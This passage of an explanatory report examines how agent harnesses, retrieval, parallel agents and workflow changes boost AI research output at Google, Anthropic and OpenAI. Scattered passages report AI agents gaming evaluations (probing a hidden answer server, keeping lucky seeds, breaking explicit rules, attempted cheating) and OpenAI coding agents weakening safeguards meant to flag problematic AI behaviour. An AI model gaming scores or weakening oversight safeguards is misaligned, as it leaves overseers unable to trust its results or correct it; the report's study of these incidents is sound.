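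In each of these cases, the comparison is with the code Google already had. To test the loop itself, Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of it on two mathematical problems, including the search for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. With the same computing budget, the results were worse when the model was given only the original program each time or when the prompt lacked background material. On the matrix problem, they were also worse with a small model alone, so the weights mattered too. These tests did not cover Google's infrastructure, and they don't show how much Gemini 2.0 would have improved the kernel if engineers had prompted it many times without the loop.

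The kernel gain needed no weights newer than Gemini 2.0's, so it was possible from the day that model came out. Achieving it also required the loop, a timing test and some days of running.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now routinely uses the system in designing its next TPUs. In two days, the system found better cache replacement policies (the rules for which data to drop from fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google also released newer Gemini models during that year, so these results don't separate the loop's contribution from that of the newer models.

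Copies of AlphaEvolve provide cleaner evidence. *TurboEvolve* (2026) changed the loop and kept the model fixed. It reports needing about 73 per cent fewer model calls than OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to evaluate the same number of programs with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The cost fell by 64 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with better final scores on seven of eight tasks, and by 79 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash, with better final scores on six of eight. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine benchmark problems five months after Google's announcement.

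*AVO* (2026) replaces the single model call that proposes each edit with a full coding agent running Opus 4.6. The agent can look up documentation, compile the code, measure where it spends its time, and consult the history of its earlier edits. The agent was not adapted for kernels and is also used for ordinary software work.

### One model, two harnesses

Companies rarely publish results for the same model on the same research task in two different harnesses, but Anthropic did so in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to make a kernel run as fast as possible. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about one hour to reach a 4x speedup, eight hours for 200x and forty hours for 300x.

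With the same weights, Opus 4.6 achieved a best speedup of 190-fold in Anthropic's standard harness and 427-fold in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that the first result is equivalent to just under a day of expert work and the second to more than a week.

Both numbers are best results rather than averages, and a best result rises with the number of attempts. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each evaluation but does not describe the experimental harness, so part of the gap may come from more attempts or longer runs. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 consistently broke explicit rules in two subtasks of a kernel evaluation. Even so, the experimental harness more than doubled the best of many attempts, which looks more like expansion than elicitation unless that harness had a far larger budget.

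Anthropic read the result as a sign of "capability overhang", meaning ability that a model already has but that current tools don't bring out. The gain was available at launch, since Anthropic measured it before the release, but it was visible only because somebody had tried a second harness. The second harness didn't change the verdict on this test, because the average score in the standard harness already exceeded Anthropic's threshold of a 100-fold speedup.

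According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system cards, the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 399-fold on the task, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6 in the standard harness. On this one test, Opus 4.6 in a better harness had at least matched the new model about two months earlier.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop in March 2026. A person writes the instructions, and a coding agent edits the training code of a small language model. According to Garry's List, every experiment gets exactly five minutes of training, whatever the agent has changed. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Counting bytes instead of tokens lets the agent change the model's vocabulary without distorting the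 comparison. Because of the time limit, a larger network helps only if it improves the score despite training more slowly. The agent saves each improvement to the code's version history and builds on it.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let the agent run for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. When he applied those changes to a larger model, it trained 11 per cent faster.

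The test on the larger model is the most informative part, because 20 winners out of 700 noisy five-minute runs could easily include some that won by chance. The test also checks a weakness of the design. With a fixed time limit, the best settings depend on the machine's speed, so the agent tunes the code for one particular GPU.

*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a shorter session in which an agent improved the score by 2.82 per cent in 10.5 hours on a single GPU. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update to its weights. Skilled researchers had already spent months tuning the code, but the agent also noticed that one group of weights had no regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights from growing too large.

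The baseline in both runs is the hand-tuned code the agent started from. A conventional automatic search over settings would be a stronger baseline, since it can also halve a batch size, but it could not have found the missing penalty unless a person had listed that as an option. Fortune doesn't name the model used for the 700 experiments. Whichever it was, the loop added only instructions, a time limit and a score, and Karpathy could have set those up on the day the model came out.

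### Automated alignment researchers

The loops described so far mostly tune existing code for speed or efficiency. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tried a more open-ended problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

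The score was the performance gap recovered. If w is the weak teacher's accuracy, g the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and s its accuracy after training with only the teacher's help, then

PGR = (s − w) / (g − w).

For example, if w were 60 per cent and g were 80 per cent, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4 per cent. Both models were small, so each training run took less than two hours.

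Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, including the training runs. The comparison was uneven because the agents could invent their own methods and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked.

The light harness gave each agent its own isolated computer, some shared training code, a forum for posting findings, a store for code, and access to a server that held the correct answers and returned only a score. The nine agents progressed faster and reached a higher final score when each had a different, loosely worded direction than when all chose freely, because the undirected agents soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training. In smaller development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow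 a fixed sequence of steps from idea to full experiment. Those agents went straight to a full training run, while agents without a prescribed sequence first ran a quick test of whether the idea could work.

Wen and colleagues also argue against using AlphaEvolve-style search for this kind of problem. A search guided only by scores may abandon a good idea because one run failed. An agent that reads the training log can find that the gradients exploded, fix the setting that caused it and run the idea again.

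The agents also exploited the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. The server was meant to keep the correct answers secret, but an agent could find the right answer to a test question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score went up. Agents did this for the questions they were least sure of. They also trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next one. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which were correct, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extreme, around ten across hundreds of hours.

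The results generalized only partly. The agents had developed their methods on chat data, and the team tested two of them on mathematics and coding problems. The best method worked on both, and the other failed on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' top methods at full scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

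The team published about two months after Opus 4.6 was released. The same model could have produced the 0.97 result at launch, given the datasets, the scoring server and five days. Anthropic would have learned more about the model's research ability from this test than from the kernel task, but the test did not exist yet.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tightened the scoring. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, to train out of small models one at a time. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The score was the geometric mean of three to five benchmark results, calculated by multiplying them together and taking a root. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, rather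 than the 60 per cent an ordinary average would give. A second model read each method's code before it ran, and the agents never saw the test questions or one further benchmark that the researchers held back.

For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. The best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Anthropic also reports attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent.

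Giving the agents different human ideas to start from had improved the results earlier, but it no longer did. The cause is unclear because both the model and the problems had changed, but Opus 4.8 may need less steering than Opus 4.6 did.

The follow-up also included a test closer to production work. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Their best method closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

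### Slow trials and hand-built scores

Many decisions about a large model can't be tested quickly. A change to the training data may show its effect only at full scale, weeks into a run. Research loops therefore use a substitute that takes less compute, such as a small model, a simulator or a short run, and how well they work depends on how well the substitute predicts the real result. Google's simulator predicted the savings in its data centres well, but the small models in the weak-to-strong experiment predicted much less about Sonnet 4.

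The gains also arrive slowly. A faster kernel helps only later training runs, and Novikov and colleagues say such improvements take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

Building the score can take longer than running the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it to valid solutions. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. But a good evaluation can be reused. Once a company has a reliable timing test for its kernels, it can run the loop again for each new chip and with each new model, with little extra work.

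## Internal tools, retrieval and written knowledge

In the training loss example, the agent found the faulty shuffle partly because the team's notes described the formula behind it. If an engineer had mentioned the formula only in a meeting, the agent would have had to work it out from the code and might have missed it. During a run, an agent has what it learned in training, its input and whatever its tools can fetch. A company can therefore get better results from the same model by changing what the agent can reach.

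The fullest public account of a team doing this comes from OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a few engineers set themselves a rule against writing code by hand and built an internal software product with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which wrote all the code. The team spent most of its effort on the code repository and the tools around Codex, and less on the loop that calls the model.

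### What the team put within the agent's reach

Codex loads an instruction file called AGENTS.md at the start of every session. The team first put everything into that file. This left less room for the task and the code, and so many rules were marked as important that the agent couldn't tell which ones mattered. The file also went out of date quickly and was hard to check automatically. The team cut it to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents for a folder of longer documents, which the agent opens when a task needs them.

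The folder holds design documents marked as verified or not, plans that log progress and decisions, and a file that grades each part of the product for quality. If engineers settle a question in Slack, someone has to put the answer in the repository, or the agent will work without it. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview about the project, Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a missing timeout. An engineer can ask Codex to add the timeout and to update the reliability document to require one for every future network call.

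Each task also gets its own temporary store of logs and performance measurements that the agent can search. An engineer can then ask Codex to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds. Codex can work on this in a small research loop, timing the start itself, changing something and timing it again.

The team also gave every change its own running copy of the application. Codex opens the copy, reproduces the bug, applies a fix, restarts the application and tries again. Before this, testing had become the bottleneck because Codex produced code faster than the engineers could try it out.

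Each part of the product has a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. A linter, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns, rejects any change that breaks this rule. The team wrote the linter's error messages to explain how to fix the problem, so the agent reads the relevant rule just after breaking it. When a written rule doesn't work well enough, the team turns it into an automatic check.

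Outside evidence suggests that such messages help when the agent couldn't have worked out the repair alone. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made tool calls fail and varied only the error message returned to five OpenAI models. When a service had reached its rate limit, the models recovered in 6 per cent of runs with the message "Wait before retrying." and in 88 per cent when the message named the call to repeat. But when the agent's own call contained the error, such as a missing field, every wording gave results within four points of "Operation failed."

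Poor advice hurt the strongest model most. When logins had expired, Xu and Wu added a suggestion to run a terminal command, which the agents could not do. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75 to 6 per cent, although the login tool it needed was on its list of tools.

Transcripts from *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long office and design tasks, show a similar pattern. Agents recovered from more than 85 per cent of errors that came with structured, compiler-style feedback, but from only 17 per cent of ambiguous configuration errors. General advice on how to recover is less useful. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) found that it changed success by between −8 and +1 percentage points compared with a neutral reminder. A revised version helped the small GPT-4o mini, but the stronger models were already finishing every task that could be rescued. The OpenAI linter's messages are probably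 the useful kind, because no model can guess a team's private rule about layers from a failed build.

### What five months produced

The repository was empty in late August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and Codex had opened and merged roughly 1,500 changes. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end, averaging 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

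Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than coding by hand. If both estimates are right, the team must have worked about fourteen times faster than by hand for the remaining three and a half months. Lopopolo blames the slow start on missing tools and structure, not on the model. When a run failed, the engineers usually worked out what Codex lacked, had it build the missing piece, and split the goal into smaller steps, instead of telling it to try harder.

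That explanation of the tooling gain is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The tenfold saving is only an estimate, because no second team built the same product without the tools. The count of merged changes is also hard to interpret. A million lines over 1,500 changes is nearly 700 lines per change, and each engineer would have had to read well over 2,000 lines a day to keep up. The engineers did not try to read it all. Agents reviewed most of the changes, and any human review mostly came after the merge.

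The model also changed several times. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex during the slow first six weeks, in September 2025 (OpenAI, *Lançamento de upgrades do Codex*, 2025). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed on 19 November and GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December, the dates of OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025). So better tools and better models arrived together, and the account doesn't separate their effects.

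One observation comes close to isolating the model's effect. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team was merging about 3.5 changes per engineer per day at the end of December. After the holiday the engineers switched to GPT-5.2, did no other work on the repository, and reached five to ten. The rise came from the model, but the team had spent four months preparing the repository, and nobody measured what GPT-5.2 would have added in an unprepared one.

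The product was a desktop application, which can be run to check within minutes whether a button works. Much of AI research is less suited to this approach. Lopopolo also says that turning a new idea into a first prototype and the most difficult restructuring of existing code still needed close steering. Designing a new kind of experiment is more like building a prototype than fixing a bug. But a research group also needs data pipelines, dashboards and test suites, and much of that work resembles what the OpenAI team automated.

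### Retrieval in OpenAI's data agent

A table of contents is enough for one repository, but not for a company with tens of thousands of data tables, many of them nearly identical. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions from employees, including research staff, using more than 70,000 datasets. One table may include logged-out users while a similar one omits them, and the column names don't show the difference. A research team looking through thousands of old experiments has much the same problem.

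The agent draws on six layers of context.

| Layer | What it holds | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table usage | Column names and types, links between tables, past queries | How people normally join and filter the tables |
| Human annotations | Descriptions by the experts who know the data | Business meaning and known pitfalls |
| Code enrichment | Codex's reading of the code that produces each table | What the table leaves out and how fresh it is |
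| Institutional knowledge | Slack, Google Docs and Notion | Launches, incidents and official definitions of metrics |
| Memory | Corrections saved from earlier conversations | Filters that nobody could infer from the other layers |
| Runtime context | Live queries to the data warehouse | Facts when the stored description is missing or stale |

A daily job merges the first three layers into one description per table. It then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the system also embeds it and gives the model only the closest descriptions. The model writes a database query, runs it and inspects the result. If the result has no rows, for example, the model looks for a wrong join or filter and tries again.

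Xu and colleagues illustrate the memory layer with a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds. This is a single example, and it doesn't show whether the answer was accurate. Memory matters most for odd facts. In one case, the agent could select the users in an experiment only by matching an exact string from the experiment's settings, a string it had no way to guess.

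To check the agent, the team keeps a set of questions with handwritten "golden" queries. The team runs the agent's query and the golden one and compares both the code and the resulting data, because two different queries can be equally correct. A grading model gives a score and an explanation. These tests run continuously during development, so the team can notice when a change to the context makes the answers worse. OpenAI has not published any scores, so it isn't clear how much each layer contributes.

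According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), OpenAI's team first connected the agent to about 40 tools, and the model kept choosing the wrong one among several that did similar jobs. Cutting the number to about 13 fixed this. The team also had to rank past queries, because most were throwaway explorations, and the agent now favours queries behind heavily used dashboards. Finally, the team replaced step-by-step instructions with a statement of the goal, because rigid steps often misled the agent.

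Emma Tang, the team's head, told VentureBeat that two engineers built the agent in three months without any extra training of the model. The team estimates that it saves two to four hours per query, but some of those queries are ones nobody would have spent four hours on. Tang also described the model as overconfident. It would pick a table and start the analysis, so the team now prompts it to check more sources first.

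Like the coding experiment, the data agent has changed models, from GPT-5.2 in January 2026 to GPT-5.5 by the time of ByteByteGo's article. Its context layers carried over, which is one advantage of keeping knowledge outside the model's weights.

### When written guidance helps

Controlled tests of instruction files are much less encouraging than OpenAI's accounts. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories, with no instruction file, an agent-generated one, or the developers' own. Generated files lowered the success rate by about 2 per cent and developers' files raised it by about 2.4 per cent, but neither difference was statistically significant. Generated files also increased the cost by 23 per cent. Many instruction files contain an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help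 agents reach the relevant files sooner.

The agents did follow the files. They used a repository's special tools about 2.5 times per task when the file named them and almost never when it didn't. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend that the files include only what an agent could not learn from the repository itself.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) suggests why the success rate hardly moves. In 288 runs on 17 tasks, with two agents, neither a full instruction file nor a searchable set of documents measurably changed it. Khatri found that in the near misses the agents usually knew what to do but did it slightly wrong. The study is small and, by its own estimate, had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. In one repository, though, where the instruction file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran that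 suite less often and finished about 24 per cent sooner.

A missing fact can stop an agent completely, as when it needs the exact name of an experiment, or waste its time, as with the slow tests. On most repair tasks, the facts are already in the code and more text only adds cost. So the running copies, the measurements and the checks probably helped the OpenAI team more than its table of contents did. Instruction files may still help with qualities that a single task doesn't measure, such as consistency across hundreds of changes. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that code complexity rose by 53 per cent after agents arrived in repositories without such files and by 27 per cent in those with them. The study can't rule out that teams that write instructions are simply more careful in general.

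### Stale documents and other upkeep

Written knowledge goes out of date when the code changes and nobody updates the text. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found, in a sample of company repositories, that teams never modified 73.8 per cent of their agent configuration files after first committing them.

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the code used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. The agents probably favour the file because harnesses present it to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output,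 which models learn to give lower priority. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code priority raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent.

Real stale lines in instruction files tend to do less obvious damage. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three from active projects. One named a test folder that had since moved. Agents ran the old command in 78 of 80 runs. It tested nothing, but the shell reported success because of how the agents shortened the output. They recovered and fixed the bugs, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra tool calls per run. None of the agents corrected the instruction file, so every later run that needs the command will hit the same problem.

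The remedies also add work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each rule an owner, a reason, a trigger for review and a condition for deleting it. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one large codebase, describes a program that warns the agent when code has changed but its documentation has not. The project added the program after outdated documents misled agents at least twice. At OpenAI, automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

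Code can also mislead an agent, because Codex copies the patterns it finds, including bad ones. Lopopolo reports that the engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person could approve in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

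Tools like these don't transfer easily. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and the repository's rigid structure, with about 500 separate packages for seven people, would be strange almost anywhere else. OpenAI's data agent depends on having the code that produces every table in a single repository, and few companies have that. A new model can also make existing tools unsuitable. Lopopolo told Latent Space that GPT-5.3 could run commands in the background, which made it less likely to wait for slow builds. The team spent a week rebuilding its build system so every build finished in under a minute.

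## Parallel agents and reorganised research work

Engineers who watch an agent work can waste most of its speed, even with a good harness, searchable notes and a fast build system. The same model gets more done if people run several agents at once, leave them alone for longer, have other agents check the results first and let agents monitor training runs.

### How many agents one person can use

The useful number of agents depends on how much human attention each task takes. Suppose a researcher spends 10 minutes explaining a task, the agent works alone for 60 minutes, and checking the result takes another 20. If the researcher waits for each result, a task takes 90 minutes and about five fit into an eight-hour day. If the researcher starts other agents during the wait, each task takes only 30 minutes of the day, and 16 fit. With s minutes to explain, t minutes for the run and c minutes to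 check, the number of agents one person can keep busy is

n = (s + t + c) / (s + c),

which is 3 in this example. A fourth agent would only add to a pile of unchecked work.

One person can run more agents at once when each agent can work alone for longer. If an agent can work alone for three hours on a bigger task that still needs only 30 minutes of attention, one person can keep seven agents busy, and each finished task contains more work. TBPN Digest (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex could work on a hard task for more than seven hours, long enough to run overnight. Longer runs are also riskier, because a mistake in the first ten minutes can waste all the hours after it.

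Having an agent review the work before a person does lowers c, the time a person spends checking each task. If c falls from 20 minutes to 5, the researcher can finish 32 tasks a day. By September 2025 Codex could review every proposed code change without a prompt from the engineer. The time saved is only useful if the reviewing agent is reliable, and two agents running the same model may well miss the same mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A second agent's approval is a poor substitute for a person's when a change affects safeguards like these.

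Several agents can also share one task if its parts are independent. For example, each agent can investigate a different suspected cause of a jump in the loss. But ten agents editing the same training script get in each other's way, and agents that choose their own ideas may settle on the same few, as Wen and colleagues' did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a team of ten people doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person, and there is no obvious reason why agents would be different.

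Agents are better suited to watching training runs than to almost any other research task. A large run lasts for weeks, and somebody has to notice when it breaks. An agent can read the measurements every few minutes all night, restart a crashed machine and wake a person if the loss jumps. If a run on 10,000 chips goes wrong at 3 a.m. and nobody looks until 9, the delay wastes 60,000 chip-hours. An agent can save most of them by raising the alarm, even if it doesn't understand the fault.

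### One experiment in six phases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI used this scheme to classify the text that its researchers' agents wrote between January and August 2026, and published the result in *Research acceleration* (2026). To illustrate the phases, suppose the team with the faulty data shuffle wants to know whether the replacement also gives better models on other data.

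Agents do least in the first step, deciding whether a question deserves a week on the cluster when the same chips could test a new optimiser. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of their output, and OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. However, the amount of text is a crude measure of how much planning agents do. Because dropping a project takes one sentence and building one takes thousands of lines, planning would be a small share of their output even if they did half of it.

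Designing an experiment means choosing the datasets, model sizes and number of repeat runs. An agent can draft this plan and notice that two runs per setting are too few. In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff criticised agents' research judgement about which ideas deserve a test, and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the long first stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra.

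The team then has to build the new shuffle, a test that every example comes up exactly once, and the code that launches the comparison. Agents write more at this stage than at any other. Code for research and infrastructure was already their largest category in January, and it has grown since. Their success varies a lot with the kind of code. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help in only 25 per cent of tasks involving inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A shuffle is far simpler, and a short script can check it.

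Agents look most dependable when running experiments. OpenAI estimated a 79 per cent success rate for agents monitoring training runs without help. Agents also handle many of the crashes and configuration errors that researchers used to take to another team. The Rundown AI describes a similar case at Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

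Analysing the results means comparing the losses and working out whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. An agent can do the arithmetic and draw the plots in minutes, but it can also write a convincing explanation of a difference that is only noise, so the researcher still has to read the analysis closely. The last phase is to tell colleagues about the finding and file it in the notes. Agents can easily draft the write-up, but if its conclusion is wrong, the next agent that searches the notes will probably take it as fact.

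### What OpenAI measured by September

OpenAI's September report covers its research organisation up to mid-August 2026 and is based mostly on logs of coding-agent use. In the report, "researcher" means anyone in that organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It added up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents, and divided the total into eight-hour days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. Before June, agents' total running time was below that of human labour. The figure measures activity rather than research, since an hour an agent spends repeating a failing command counts as much as an hour spent finding a bug.

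At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with Codex use, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. Researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments anyway.

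Researchers also asked each other for less help. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another human-staffed channel. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. This is better evidence of the agent's usefulness than its running time, since researchers who could have asked a colleague evidently found the agent good enough. It doesn't show how often the agent was right.

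OpenAI had an agent classify past sessions by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. The classifier left out sessions with unclear outcomes, which could inflate these rates, because tasks with a clear outcome are also the ones an agent can check itself. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once.

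OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The qualification "under human direction" is important because people often had to step in.

### The November figures

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. It groups the measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs are agent use, its cost relative to staff, and how researchers divide their time. The process measures cover research activity and researchers' own views. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark results into one scale. Only the index measures how good the models are. Code and experiments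 are intermediate steps, and Kwa warns that AI can greatly speed up people's work on code that is barely useful.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Model use per day, median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Model use per day, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The median researcher's use, measured in dollars, roughly quadrupled in two months, while average running time less than doubled. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but an hour of agent work had probably become much more expensive. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's list of possible causes includes more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in model behaviour and harnesses. Dollar figures like these therefore can't show how much of the growth came from people reorganising their work.

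Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. If a three-hour task needs 30 minutes of a researcher's attention per attempt, and the researcher discards every failure and tries again, a finished task takes on average about 130 minutes of the researcher's time at March's rate (30 ÷ 0.23) and about 65 at October's. Delegating the task therefore saves about 50 minutes at March's rate and 115 at October's.

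The uneven success rates also affect which tasks are worth delegating. If the 25 per cent rate for inference code held for a task that would take a researcher three hours, delegating it would be worthwhile only if it took less than 45 minutes of the researcher's attention. At the 79 per cent rate for monitoring runs, the limit would be about two hours and 20 minutes.

OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison and cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the doubling cannot be attributed to better agents alone. Learning which tasks to give agents is still a real gain, since a researcher who stops giving them jobs they always fail at will get a higher success rate from the same model. The ratings are also automated. Vaughan (2026) points out that an earlier OpenAI paper used a model to estimate how long tasks would take a person but did not report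 how accurate those estimates were. If such a classifier overestimates human time, it will class some easy tasks as hard.

New models also arrived throughout the year, and Astra models were already running inside the company by August. Neither report compares different ways of working while keeping the model the same.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 30 per cent of the team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR judged a staff survey on model use to be weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

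All of these numbers come from the company that sells Codex, but Epoch AI made an outside estimate from Codex's public code. It had language models estimate how long each merged change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of contributor-days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Even so, one person watching one agent would struggle to produce that much work in a day.

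Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes different measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where compute goes. On the first measure, The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates.

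### Adoption lag

Adoption lag is the delay between the release of a model or tool and people making full use of it. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, 2026). In August, about 40 per cent of its employees used Codex, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, and the average worker still spent less than a tenth of their tokens on it. The average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex by December. The legal, finance and recruiting departments did so around April 2026, a year after the release.

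OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) attributes part of the growth to better models and new features released that year. But these don't easily explain why engineers and lawyers at the same company switched four months apart. Features that suited office work may account for some of that gap, and the rest looks like a lag in adoption.

People who have switched also keep increasing their use. Median use in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. In one week of June, 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at once, while 63.9 per cent of individual customers never ran two at once. Staff have advantages that customers lack, such as free use and access to unreleased models, but much of the difference is probably due to habit.

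The lag is partly because people have to learn which tasks to hand over and how to describe them. Teams also have to write down what the agents need to know and give them access to systems. Once one person has done some of this work, others can quickly reuse it. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6 per cent of Codex users use skills, which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. Such sharing may be why the later departments switched much faster than the engineers had.

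Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the recent growth in researchers' use, measured at API prices. At that rate, use would be eight times as high three months after a model's launch as in its first week. Growth for one fixed model must be lower, because the trend includes moves to new and more expensive models, but a measurement from launch week would still miss much of the model's eventual effect. Use also varied widely between researchers. In August the heaviest tenth used more than ten times as much as the median, with largely the same models available to both, so ordinary users had a lot of room to catch up, though agents won't suit some of their jobs as well.

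### Review, compute and direction

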